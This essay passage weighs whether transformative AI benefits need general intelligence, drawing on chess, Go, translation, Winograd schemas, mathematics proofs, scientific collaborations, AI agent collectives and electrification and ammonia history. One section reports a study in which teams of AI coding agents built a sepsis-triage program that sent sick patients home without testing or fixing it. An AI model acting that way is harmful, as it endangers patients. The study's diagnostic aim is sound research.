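In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that by building a successful chess machine, "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." Chess has too many possible games for a computer to examine them all. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so there are about 35⁸, or 2 trillion, ways to play the next four moves by each side. According to the Computer History Museum, researchers saw early on that brute force wouldn't work on the hardware of the time, and Newell and Simon proposed using rules of thumb, as people do.

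In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It used a method from the early days of computer chess:

1. It looked several moves ahead and gave each resulting position a score, based on the pieces left and other features.
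2. It worked backwards, assuming that each player would always choose the move with the best score for their own side.
3. It skipped any line of play that could no longer affect the choice. At best, this reduces the 2 trillion lines to about 3 million positions.

Special chips let Deep Blue examine about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing except play chess.

Davis wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their 1996 match, and he already considered Hofstadter's prediction refuted. He noted that Deep Blue couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?" But he thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where the program was weak and exploiting it, which Deep Blue couldn't do. Deep Blue's victory in the rematch showed that a machine can win at chess without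 this ability, but not that the ability is unimportant elsewhere.

After Deep Blue's victory, many people saw Go as the real test. A typical Go position allows about 250 moves, and counting stones is a poor way to tell who is winning. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a computer a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, in 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo used one neural network to find promising moves, another to estimate the chance of winning from each position, and a search program that combined the two. The networks had learned from human games and then from millions of games that AlphaGo played against itself.

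A successor, AlphaZero, used a single, fairly general method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each player the method produced was narrow.

Game-playing programs can still have weaknesses that a person would notice. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board. Another program had found the weakness, but Pelrine exploited it without a computer's help during the games. Kasparov had exploited Deep Blue's weaknesses in a similar way.

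### "The box was in the pen"

The best-argued prediction was about translation. Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) gives the example of a passage in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator often needs a different word for each. Every competent reader chooses the enclosure, but Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to do so.

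To choose correctly for the right reason, the reader has to know that:

- a toy box is much bigger than a writing pen but smaller than a playpen;
- a solid object has to fit inside whatever it is in;
- the writer is probably describing ordinary events, not a dream or a fairy tale.

The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a machine could find a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already understands the text. A program that relies on neighbouring words might correctly interpret "pen" as a writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it would wrongly do the same in "The inkstand was in the pen".

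His colleagues asked why they couldn't just give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". In a sense, people know infinitely many facts, because they can infer new ones whenever they need them. Somebody who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than ten. Nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to make such inferences when a person would.

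Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that even for scientific texts, the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". Oettinger (1963), who also worked on machine translation, broadly agreed with his critique.

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, also criticised the "overestimation of statistics", but statistical training eventually solved the problem. Early statistical systems mostly counted which translations went with which nearby words or phrases, so the inkstand sentences would still have been hard for them. Neural networks go further, in roughly this way:

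1. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers, which start out random.
2. During training it repeatedly predicts a word, either the next one in a text or the next one in a translation. A program then adjusts the numbers to make the prediction a little better.
3. The training text mentions babies in playpens, pigs in pens and pens in pockets. The network predicts such phrases better if its numbers distinguish large things from small ones, and containers from their usual contents.
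4. When the network reads a new sentence, it changes the numbers for "pen" according to the other words and their order. The two inkstand sentences can therefore get different translations.

In 2022 Gabriel Grand and colleagues showed that the numbers used to represent words contain information about the size of things. They found the direction from words such as "small" to words such as "large", and measured how far along it the names of animals and objects fell. These positions broadly matched people's ratings of how big the animals and objects are.

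The network in effect weighs how common each meaning of "pen" is against how well it fits the sentence. Suppose that "pen" means a writing pen 50 times as often as it means an enclosure, but that a mention of an enclosure is 5,000 times as likely to describe a box inside it as a mention of a writing pen is. The odds then favour the enclosure by 5,000 / 50, or 100 to 1. These figures are invented, but they show how a network can choose the less common meaning without anyone giving it a rule about size.

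Bar-Hillel's own example is easier than he thought, because a program with no information about size could still guess "playpen" from the words "toy" and "Little John". The inkstand sentence is a better test, and current language models routinely handle sentences like it.

In 2016 Google began switching its translation service to a neural network trained only on translations. The network did just one task, so it was narrow, but its training text covered almost every subject. By 2024 general language models were among the best systems for most language pairs in the main annual translation contest. Their translations of ordinary documents between common languages are often as good as a professional's, though they do worse in languages with little text to learn from. Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, but wrong that machines could not get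 it, because much of that knowledge was already in text people had written for one another.

### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, Leora Morgenstern and Davis turned this kind of difficulty into a test named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who had published an early example. In one question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the machine has to say what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The two versions are otherwise identical, so a program that only associates words should do no better than chance on the pair.

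In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% on questions related to Winograd schemas, not much better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 71% on the main set of schemas in 2019. Later that year, another language model scored 90%, close to the human level, after extra training on about 40,000 similar questions.

Part of this success came from shortcuts. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that word associations were enough to answer 37 of the 273 questions. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs much more often than trees. The model that had scored 90% scored 79% on a harder set, from which a program had removed many questions with such clues. People scored 94% on that set, and GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023.

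Shortcuts explain some of the early scores on the Winograd Schema Challenge but not the later progress. Davis, Morgenstern and others conceded in a 2022 paper that language models had defeated the test, but they still didn't think the models had reliable common sense. A model can resolve nearly every pronoun and still make foolish mistakes in a long plan.

These models had broad training but were very far from general intelligence. GPT-2 often contradicted itself within a page and was bad at simple arithmetic. An ability that had seemed to require human-level understanding of the world came years before most other human abilities.

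### Research mathematics

Shapiro counted reasoning among the AI-complete areas, and proving theorems is its purest form. Roger Penrose went further in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), arguing from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that mathematicians can see truths that no fixed set of rules can prove, so no computer could fully match their understanding. Simon and Newell had been too optimistic in 1958, when they predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and become world chess champion.

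Narrow programs had some successes. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s, after searching for about eight days. EQP worked only on equations, and found the proof by combining them in a huge number of ways. In 2024 two specialised DeepMind systems together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard while working in ordinary language.

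AI models solved important open problems in 2026, when OpenAI's unreleased model produced hundreds of results and Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The models found the proofs to problems that people had posed. Penrose's argument was wrong about what computers could prove, though his claim about understanding may survive, since a proof doesn't show that its author understands it.

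It is less clear that these problems required broad training. The companies have published little about how they trained the models, which probably received a great deal of extra training on mathematics. Broad models solved the problems first, but nobody has spent comparable sums on a purely mathematical system, which might have solved them first with the same funding.

### Narrow, broad or general

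| Task | Claim | Solved | What solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1979 | 1997 | Search built for one game |
| Go | 1997 | 2016 | Search and learning for one game |
| Translation, common languages | 1960 | From about 2016 | A network trained on translations about everything, then general language models |
| Winograd schemas | Early 2010s | 2019 onwards | Broadly trained language models |
| Important open problems in mathematics | 1989 | 2026 | Language models, probably with much extra training in mathematics |

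Hofstadter's claim about chess and the similar claim about Go were false. The claims about language were partly right, because the systems that succeeded had learned from text about nearly everything.

The translation network of 2016 and GPT-2 were not general intelligences, but a defender of AI-completeness could more plausibly say that the models that solved open problems in mathematics were. Closely related models can also write software for hours and design proteins, though the public models of 2026 still failed at open-ended research when Kirgis and colleagues tested them. Whether the mathematical models count as general depends on how broad a range of abilities the term requires, so mathematics is weak evidence against AI-completeness.

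People also tend to redefine a task once a machine can do it. Shapiro observed that a problem stops counting as AI as soon as somebody solves it, which leaves the field "only with its failures". His example is symbolic integration, a standard calculus exercise that was an AI project in the 1960s and later became ordinary software. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter as later saying "so what?" about Deep Blue, because its success explained nothing about how people play. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a complaint by John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, that chess programs substitute "large amounts of computation for understanding".

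These are reasonable complaints from people who want to understand the mind. They matter much less to a patient, because a drug works equally well whether or not the system that designed it understood biology. Redefining the task is fair only when the original test left out part of the job. A program that passes a medical exam has not shown that it can treat patients, whereas a chess program does the whole job of playing chess.

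### From past predictions to scientific research

Five cases are too few to show that people who say research requires general intelligence will be wrong too, and people choose these cases partly because the predictions failed memorably. Shapiro also called intelligent robotics AI-complete, because robots have to cope with new circumstances, and progress there has been slower. Optimists have a poor record as well. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

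The reasons for each outcome are more useful than the number of failed predictions. Yampolskiy says chess is not AI-complete because a starting position can hold only limited information. The board and the rules determine the best move, and a computer can score any finished game. Some research tasks are similar. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, and a simulator can score a design for a gravitational-wave detector. For tasks like these, the history of games is a good reason to expect narrow tools to succeed.

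Working out why an experiment failed and deciding whether a research question is worth years of work are more like translating Bar-Hillel's sentence, because almost any fact about the world might matter. The history of translation suggests that such tasks require broad knowledge, but also that a system can know enough to do them long before it can do everything else people do. It doesn't suggest that the tasks require an agent with goals of its own, since a translation program has none.

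Even this comparison has limits. A translator is given the whole text, and training data contain millions of finished translations. A researcher has to decide what to look at, and often nobody knows the right answer.

Bar-Hillel also warned against judging the remaining difficulty by how much a program already does. A 20-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible translations. A program that settled all but four words, and left three options for each of those, would reduce these to 81 (3⁴). He expected the remaining choices to take many times the effort already spent, and called it the "80% fallacy" to think the job was almost finished. In translation, the remaining work took more than half a century. An AI that can do 80% of a scientist's tasks could be similarly far from doing them all.

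But Bar-Hillel thought researchers should build partly automatic systems, in which a person corrects the machine's output, rather than wait for full automation. He complained that the dream of perfect machine translation had kept them from doing so. He thought such systems would save translators a good deal of time, using principles that researchers already understood. He was wrong to say "never", but for decades his practical advice was better than that of people who expected full automation soon.

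## Scientific communities as integration without a single mind

Bar-Hillel wanted one person to correct the output of one machine. Scientists divide work on a much larger scale, and many of their results depend on more knowledge than any one of them has. If a community can combine results that none of its members fully understands, perhaps integration doesn't need a single general mind, and a large set of narrow tools could do it too.

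### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compared research to a jigsaw puzzle that a group has to finish as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among people who work alone would fail, because few of each person's pieces would fit together. Giving everyone a complete set to work on alone would be little better than leaving the job to the best single solver. The group does far better if everyone works on one puzzle in sight of the others, because whenever somebody fits a piece, the rest can look for the next step it makes possible. Nobody has to direct them, and Polanyi thought a central authority would limit the group to what one person could think of.

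Scientists follow one another's progress mainly through publications. They also need to agree roughly on what counts as good work, though each can judge only a small part of science. Polanyi argues that they can agree because these parts overlap. A chemist can judge some physics and some biology, and chains of such overlaps connect astronomy to medicine. The resulting scientific opinion is "not held by any single human mind".

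Polanyi was arguing against government planning of research, and he overstated the harm of central direction. The Human Genome Project was centrally directed to a large degree and succeeded. But its leaders knew what they wanted from the start, whereas Polanyi was mainly concerned with research whose result nobody can foresee. His puzzle analogy also leaves out the judgment it often takes to tell whether two scientific results fit together, since anyone can see whether two puzzle pieces fit.

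### How scientists spread themselves across methods

A community also has to avoid putting everyone on the same approach. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They have two methods, and he assumed for simplicity that the two can't both succeed. If *n* chemists use a method, its chance of success is

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

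where *p* is the chance it would have with unlimited workers and *k* sets how quickly extra workers help. Suppose there are ten chemists, *k* is 0.2, and *p* is 60% for method I and 30% for method II.

| Chemists on method I | Chemists on method II | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 51.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 55.5% |
| 7 | 3 | 58.7% |

The best split is seven and three. But if each chemist simply picks the more promising method, all ten choose method I.

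Kitcher then supposed that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. With all ten on method I, each has a 5.2% chance of winning. Switching to method II would raise one chemist's chance to 5.4%, so one of them switches. Switching would then lower a second chemist's chance from 5.6% to 4.9%, so the rest stay. The group therefore gets just over half of the possible improvement from individual ambition, without anyone planning it.

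This works only because the chemists know how promising each method is and how many people are using it. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a page about Michael Weisberg's research, reports that he and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two of the model's main assumptions makes it behave quite differently. *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) argues that Weisberg and Muldoon's own model contains errors and fails to show that dividing the labour helps at all. So these models help explain how a community could divide its work well without a planner, but they are weaker evidence that real communities do.

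Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that a good division may depend on institutions as well as individual choices, and that moving scientists to another method is hard in practice. AI is easier to reassign, since a company can move agents or tools to a different problem almost at once.

### Navigating a ship

Hutchins, an anthropologist, studied integration in a much smaller group. Near a port, a large naval ship needs a team to keep track of its position. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, describe how the team works:

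1. Observers sight landmarks through a telescopic sight and report the direction of each one as three digits.
2. A plotter turns each report into a line on the chart. The ship should be where the lines cross.
3. Two lines would be enough to fix the position, but the plotter uses three, which form a small triangle. An unusually large triangle means that somebody has made a mistake.

An observer can do this job without thinking about where the ship is. Seifert and Hutchins saw a surprising number of mistakes, but the teams caught and corrected nearly all of them. Some ships also had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who did none of the calculations and just watched for errors.

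*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a team that lost the use of its gyrocompass while entering a harbour. The team then had to work out each direction by adding several numbers, including corrections for the magnetic compass. After a chaotic period, they settled into an efficient way of sharing the arithmetic. Nobody had designed this arrangement, since each person had simply adjusted to what seemed necessary at the time. Hutchins concluded that the organisation found the solution before any of its members did.

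### Large physics collaborations

In physics, a team may publish a number that most of its members could not have worked out. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) gives the example of a 1983 paper with 99 authors, which measured how often a beam of light produced particles containing a charm quark. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data. It then split into five regional groups, which went through more than 2 million pictures to find 47 useful events. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data.

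The people who knew the analysis best drafted the paper, and the others corrected and debated it. Even so, many of the 99 authors would not have known how the team had reached a particular figure. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it. Hardwig thought that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no individual does. He found the second easier to accept.

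ATLAS, one of the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, has about 3,000 authors. The lecture slides *HEP ex Analysis Part 1* describe how it separates two kinds of work. Performance groups study how well the detector measures things such as electrons, and recommend how everyone else should use those measurements. Physics groups use them to answer scientific questions. Someone looking for a new particle can therefore apply the recommended energy correction, with its stated uncertainty, without repeating years of calibration.

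At ATLAS, two conveners run each group for two years at a time. Within the physics groups, each analysis team has two contacts who direct its work until publication. Members from outside the team review the analysis, and the whole collaboration can comment on the draft. CERN, which hosts the experiment, doesn't normally expect further internal refereeing after a large collaboration has reviewed a paper this thoroughly. The senior coordinators see the whole programme, but only in outline. The rival CMS experiment provides an independent check on ATLAS, and the two announced the discovery of the Higgs boson together in 2012.

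### Polymath

Mathematicians have tried something closer to Polanyi's puzzle. In 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. According to the theorem, anyone who fills a fixed share of the squares in a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses must complete a line, provided the number of dimensions is high enough. He asked them to post short, unfinished ideas as they had them, instead of going away to work alone. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantial comments and found the main ideas of a proof. They numbered the comments and kept summaries on a wiki, because newcomers soon found the discussion hard to follow.

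A later project, Polymath8, had much clearer boundaries between its parts. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are less than 70 million apart. The project reduced this figure by improving three linked steps:

1. One part of the work estimated how evenly the primes are spread, and summarised the result in a couple of numbers.
2. Another used those numbers to find a value *k*. For any suitable pattern of *k* whole numbers, infinitely many shifted copies of the pattern contain at least two primes.
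3. A third looked for the narrowest suitable pattern of that size. Its width is a limit on the gap between the primes.

Zhang's *k* was 3.5 million. The project reduced it to 632, which lowered the gap to 4,680, and a method developed by James Maynard later helped lower the gap to 246. Someone could work on the last step, or write a program for it, knowing little more than *k* and the definition of a suitable pattern. Terence Tao, the mathematician who led the project, followed the whole argument.

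### General minds in narrow roles

The obvious objection is that every member of these communities is a general intelligence. An ATLAS physicist who doesn't understand a recommendation can ask the person who wrote it. *Societies of Minds* (Thagard, 1993) describes science as a network of computers, but contrasts it with a neural network, where intelligence comes from many simple units, none of which is intelligent. Each unit in Thagard's model of science is a person who can solve problems and also understand speech, diagrams and text. Science therefore shows that many general minds can know more than one, but not that narrow parts can do the same.

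The ships also support the objection. Navigators start with the simplest jobs and move up, so a plotter has usually been an observer and can guess how an observer went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins also noticed that team members seemed to take responsibility for every part of the work they could help with. Observers who treated their job as reading a meter passed on errors they could have caught by thinking about which way they were looking. After the gyrocompass failed, the team recovered because its members could talk, do arithmetic and swap jobs, none of which a program that only read bearings could have done.

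A defender of narrow tools can reply that most parts need only a shared format, as long as a few generalists maintain the connections between them. The plotter can spot a bad bearing from the triangle whether or not the observer understands navigation, and Polymath8's last step needed only a number from the other steps. ATLAS analysts use most recommendations without asking anyone about them.

This reply is convincing for work that stays stable for a while. But somebody who understood both sides had to design each format, and somebody has to change it when it stops working. The number of generalists needed therefore depends on how often the formats change. ATLAS can use the same detector for years, so its groups can rely on stable formats, whereas researchers in a new field may have to revise theirs every few weeks. The burden of knowledge also makes people who understand both sides harder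 to find.

### Collectives of narrow programs

Some groups of programs do consist of narrow parts. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II, a system for understanding spoken sentences. It had separate programs for sounds, syllables, words and phrases. Each program wrote its guesses on a shared "blackboard" and ran whenever the blackboard held something it could extend or correct, much like Polanyi's helpers. By 1976 the system understood about 90% of test sentences, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, but it needed a central scheduler to choose which program ran next. Harpy, another system from the same university, combined the different kinds of knowledge in a single network and did better.

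Protein design is a more useful example. RFdiffusion generates a shape, a second network called ProteinMPNN generates a sequence of amino acids that might fold into it, and AlphaFold predicts how that sequence would fold. Researchers keep the designs whose predicted shape matches the intended one. The three programs exchange only coordinates and sequences, and none of them can do the others' jobs. This is the arrangement the reply describes, with people choosing the target, connecting the programs and testing the results. However, it handles one recurring kind of problem, and the programs were trained on much the same known structures, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

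Connecting narrow parts more closely doesn't always help. Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, simulated communities of simple neural networks that had to interpret the same situation. He found that networks that influenced one another strongly from the start could agree too early on an interpretation that fitted the evidence badly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman later found that simulated scientists could similarly abandon a good method after they all heard about the same few unlucky results. Other researchers have shown that Zollman's effect appears only under fairly limited conditions.

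### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known AI collective to make a discovery used general models. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they can. A fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company organised the work:

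1. It divided the agents into groups whose members could send one another messages. Separate groups received versions of the problem that asked for a proof or a disproof.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours.
3. Researchers then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather each group's most useful ideas and share them between groups.
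5. A group of about 10,000 agents had the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

Assigning proof and disproof to separate groups is the kind of division of labor Kitcher recommended. Keeping the groups apart at first may also have stopped them from settling on one approach too early.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models write. They produced around 48,000 tokens per message, so they worked on their own far more than they talked. OpenAI gives no details of how the 10,000 agents in the successful group divided the proof. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the company put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

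Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous, but people chose the problem, moved agents to it and decided when to share ideas between groups. People outside OpenAI may also have contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied any influence, although the Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve for the main idea, but they turned it into a complete proof within days.

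All the agents ran on the same general model, so this success doesn't show that narrow systems working together are enough. It also doesn't show that hard problems require many agents, since single agents produced almost all of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released a month later.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

General agents can also be bad at integration. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to no more than $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the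 100 patients in the test group had sepsis, and treating 27 of them would already bring the average to $1,445.

In each team, a manager split the program into eight modules and assigned each to a different coder. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

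The main cause was probably *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. The explanation worked much less well for a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The study also covered only Anthropic's models, and because the two goals conflicted, a lower safety score partly reflects a decision to save money.

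Group chats and peer review among agents didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any module. This safety lead had much the same job as the evaluator on a ship, but could also make corrections.

The coders kept to their own modules even though they had broad abilities. Narrow tools would be confined to theirs, because a tool that can only write one module can't detect that the finished program sends sick patients home. An automatic test could count the missed cases, but a person or a broad model would still have to think of running it and decide which module to change.

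## Past transformations built from narrow technologies

People have also combined narrow technologies on the scale of whole economies. Critics of the case for general AI point out that steam power, electricity, synthetic fertiliser, vaccines and computers changed the world without general intelligence. People brought about the industrial revolution, the usual standard for a transformative benefit, with steam engines and spinning machines. The smallpox vaccine does only one thing, but it wiped out a disease that killed about 300 million people in the 20th century alone.

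These cases show that some transformative benefits don't require a machine with general intelligence. How relevant they are to AI depends on who did the thinking in each case and how long the changes took.

### Many uses without general intelligence

Economists call some of these inventions *general purpose technologies*. In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described them as technologies that spread to many industries, keep improving, and make research in those industries more productive. Electric motors, for example, saved some energy but also let engineers design better factories.

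A technology can have many uses without having general intelligence. An electric motor can drive a loom, a lift or a dentist's drill, but an engineer has to design each machine. A computer can in principle run any program, but someone has to supply the program. A general intelligence could work out by itself how to do an unfamiliar task.

Some transformative inventions have few uses. Vaccines prevent disease, and ammonia synthesis makes one chemical. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) worry that economists now count too many technologies as general purpose.

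The closest AI equivalent of ammonia synthesis is a tool like AlphaFold, which solves one important problem. Electricity is more like a broad language model that people apply to thousands of different tasks. The example of electricity is therefore a better argument that transformative benefits don't require autonomous AI than that they don't require broad AI.

### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

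In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David replied in 1990 that the dynamo, or electric generator, had been just as slow to show results. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, repeated the main figures, and his work with Wright adds the later ones:

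| Year | Electric share of power in US factories |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | About 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Every machine had to stand near a shaft, and the walls had to be strong enough to support the shafts. At first, many owners kept this layout and used electric motors to turn sections of shaft, with each section driving a group of machines. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order the work was done, and stop one department without stopping the rest.

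Cheaper power was a small part of the benefit. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, cites estimates that energy made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, while moving materials took more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill. The new layouts made moving materials cheaper.

David and Wright measure the result by *total factor productivity*, the output a factory gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In American manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

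They blame the delay largely on old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory spends $10 on labour and fuel for each item it makes. A new electric factory would spend $7, plus $4 to pay for the building and machines. Someone starting from nothing would choose electricity, because a new steam factory would also have to pay for its building. But for an owner who has already paid for a steam factory, switching would raise the cost of each item from $10 to $11, so it is better to wait until the old factory wears out.

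Electricity also had to become cheap and widely available. Its real price fell by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, but by about 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, as large power stations and regional networks replaced generators in individual factories. Wages rose sharply after mass immigration from Europe ended, which gave employers another reason to reorganise.

Damron's study of individual factories in North Carolina supports much of this account. The share of the state's cotton mills that used electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, and mills that switched became more productive than those that didn't. Factories were more likely to switch if they belonged to corporations, which could raise money more easily, or stood within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant.

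Electricity accounted for only a quarter to half of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, according to studies Damron cites. The economist Richard Langlois, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), gives more credit to America's willingness to let new businesses destroy old ones.

### Word processors and personal computers

Computers allow a more direct comparison between specialised and general machines. According to David, companies in the 1970s sold computers built for a single task, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers replaced these machines in the mid-1980s because buyers thought a general machine was more flexible and easier to upgrade.

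David suspected that this choice held productivity back. Firms had to adapt the general machine to each job, and their staff had to keep learning software that gained new features every year. He expected better results from purpose-built devices such as supermarket scanners, but admitted that nobody had the data to show that the general route was a mistake. The handheld device that spread most widely was the smartphone, another general-purpose computer, and most of the specialisation moved into its apps. This is some evidence that people prefer one machine that does many jobs cheaply to a collection of separate ones, even if it does some of the jobs less well.

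### Ammonia from air

Ammonia synthesis is a better precedent for a narrow tool. Crops need nitrogen, and air is 78% nitrogen, but its atoms are bound in tight pairs that most plants can't use. Around 1900, makers of fertiliser depended on limited natural supplies such as Chilean saltpetre. The German chemist Fritz Haber wanted to combine nitrogen from the air with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃.

According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Haber, earlier attempts had failed because the reaction was too slow at low temperatures, while at high temperatures the balance between the gases left little ammonia. High pressure shifts the balance towards ammonia, since the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two. A *catalyst*, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, lets the reaction run at a lower temperature. On 2 July 1909 Haber showed chemists from the company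 BASF an apparatus that made about a pint of liquid ammonia in five hours. It ran at 200 times atmospheric pressure and used the rare metal osmium as its catalyst, according to American Scientist.

In *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), Carl Bosch, who led the work at BASF, explained that the company still needed cheap hydrogen and nitrogen, a better catalyst, and a reactor that could withstand the heat and pressure.

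Osmium was too scarce for mass production. Bosch put the world supply at a few kilograms, and Ertl (2007), in *Reactions at Surfaces*, put it at 80 kilograms. BASF's Alwin Mittasch therefore organised a trial-and-error search, running 24 small reactors day and night for years and carrying out 20,000 tests. The best material was iron made from a Swedish ore, with small amounts of other substances added. Almost all ammonia plants still use a catalyst of this type. Yet in 1974 a leading expert said that chemists still hadn't settled whether the nitrogen reacted as pairs of atoms or as single atoms. The narrow search had found a very useful catalyst more than 60 years before anyone fully understood how it worked.

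A narrow AI tool can now shorten this kind of search. ESD News' *Researchers use AI to make green ammonia even greener* describes a machine-learning system that chose 28 metal mixtures to test from more than 8,000. The best one made ammonia seven times as fast.

But the reactor was harder to develop than the catalyst. The first large tubes burst after 80 hours. Bosch had started his career as a metallurgist, so he examined the broken steel under a microscope, which chemical engineers hardly ever did at the time. He found that hydrogen had seeped into the steel and removed its carbon, leaving it brittle. He solved this by putting a thin lining of soft steel inside a strong outer tube that had small holes in it. The lining kept the gas in, the outer tube held the pressure, and any hydrogen that leaked through the lining escaped through the holes before it could do damage.

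BASF's patent on the mixed iron catalysts dates from April 1910, and the first lined reactor from March 1911. Commercial production began on 9 September 1913, according to Smil (1999). A tool that instantly predicted the right catalyst would therefore have saved at most about ten months of the four years between Haber's demonstration and the first factory. It might have saved less, because BASF was working on two other problems at the same time.

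*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimates that fertiliser made from synthetic ammonia fed 44% of the world's people in 2000 and 48% in 2008, and that it had supported about 4 billion people born since 1908. These figures depend on a guess about how much farming would have improved without the extra nitrogen, but Smil separately estimated a similar share, almost two fifths, for the end of the twentieth century. Most of the growth in fertiliser use came after 1950, decades after the first factory opened.

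The process also did great harm. Erisman et al. link explosives made from its ammonia to 100–150 million deaths in war. Much of the fertiliser pollutes air and water. Agriculture used roughly 100 million tonnes of nitrogen in 2005, but people consumed only about 17 million tonnes of it.

### People did the thinking

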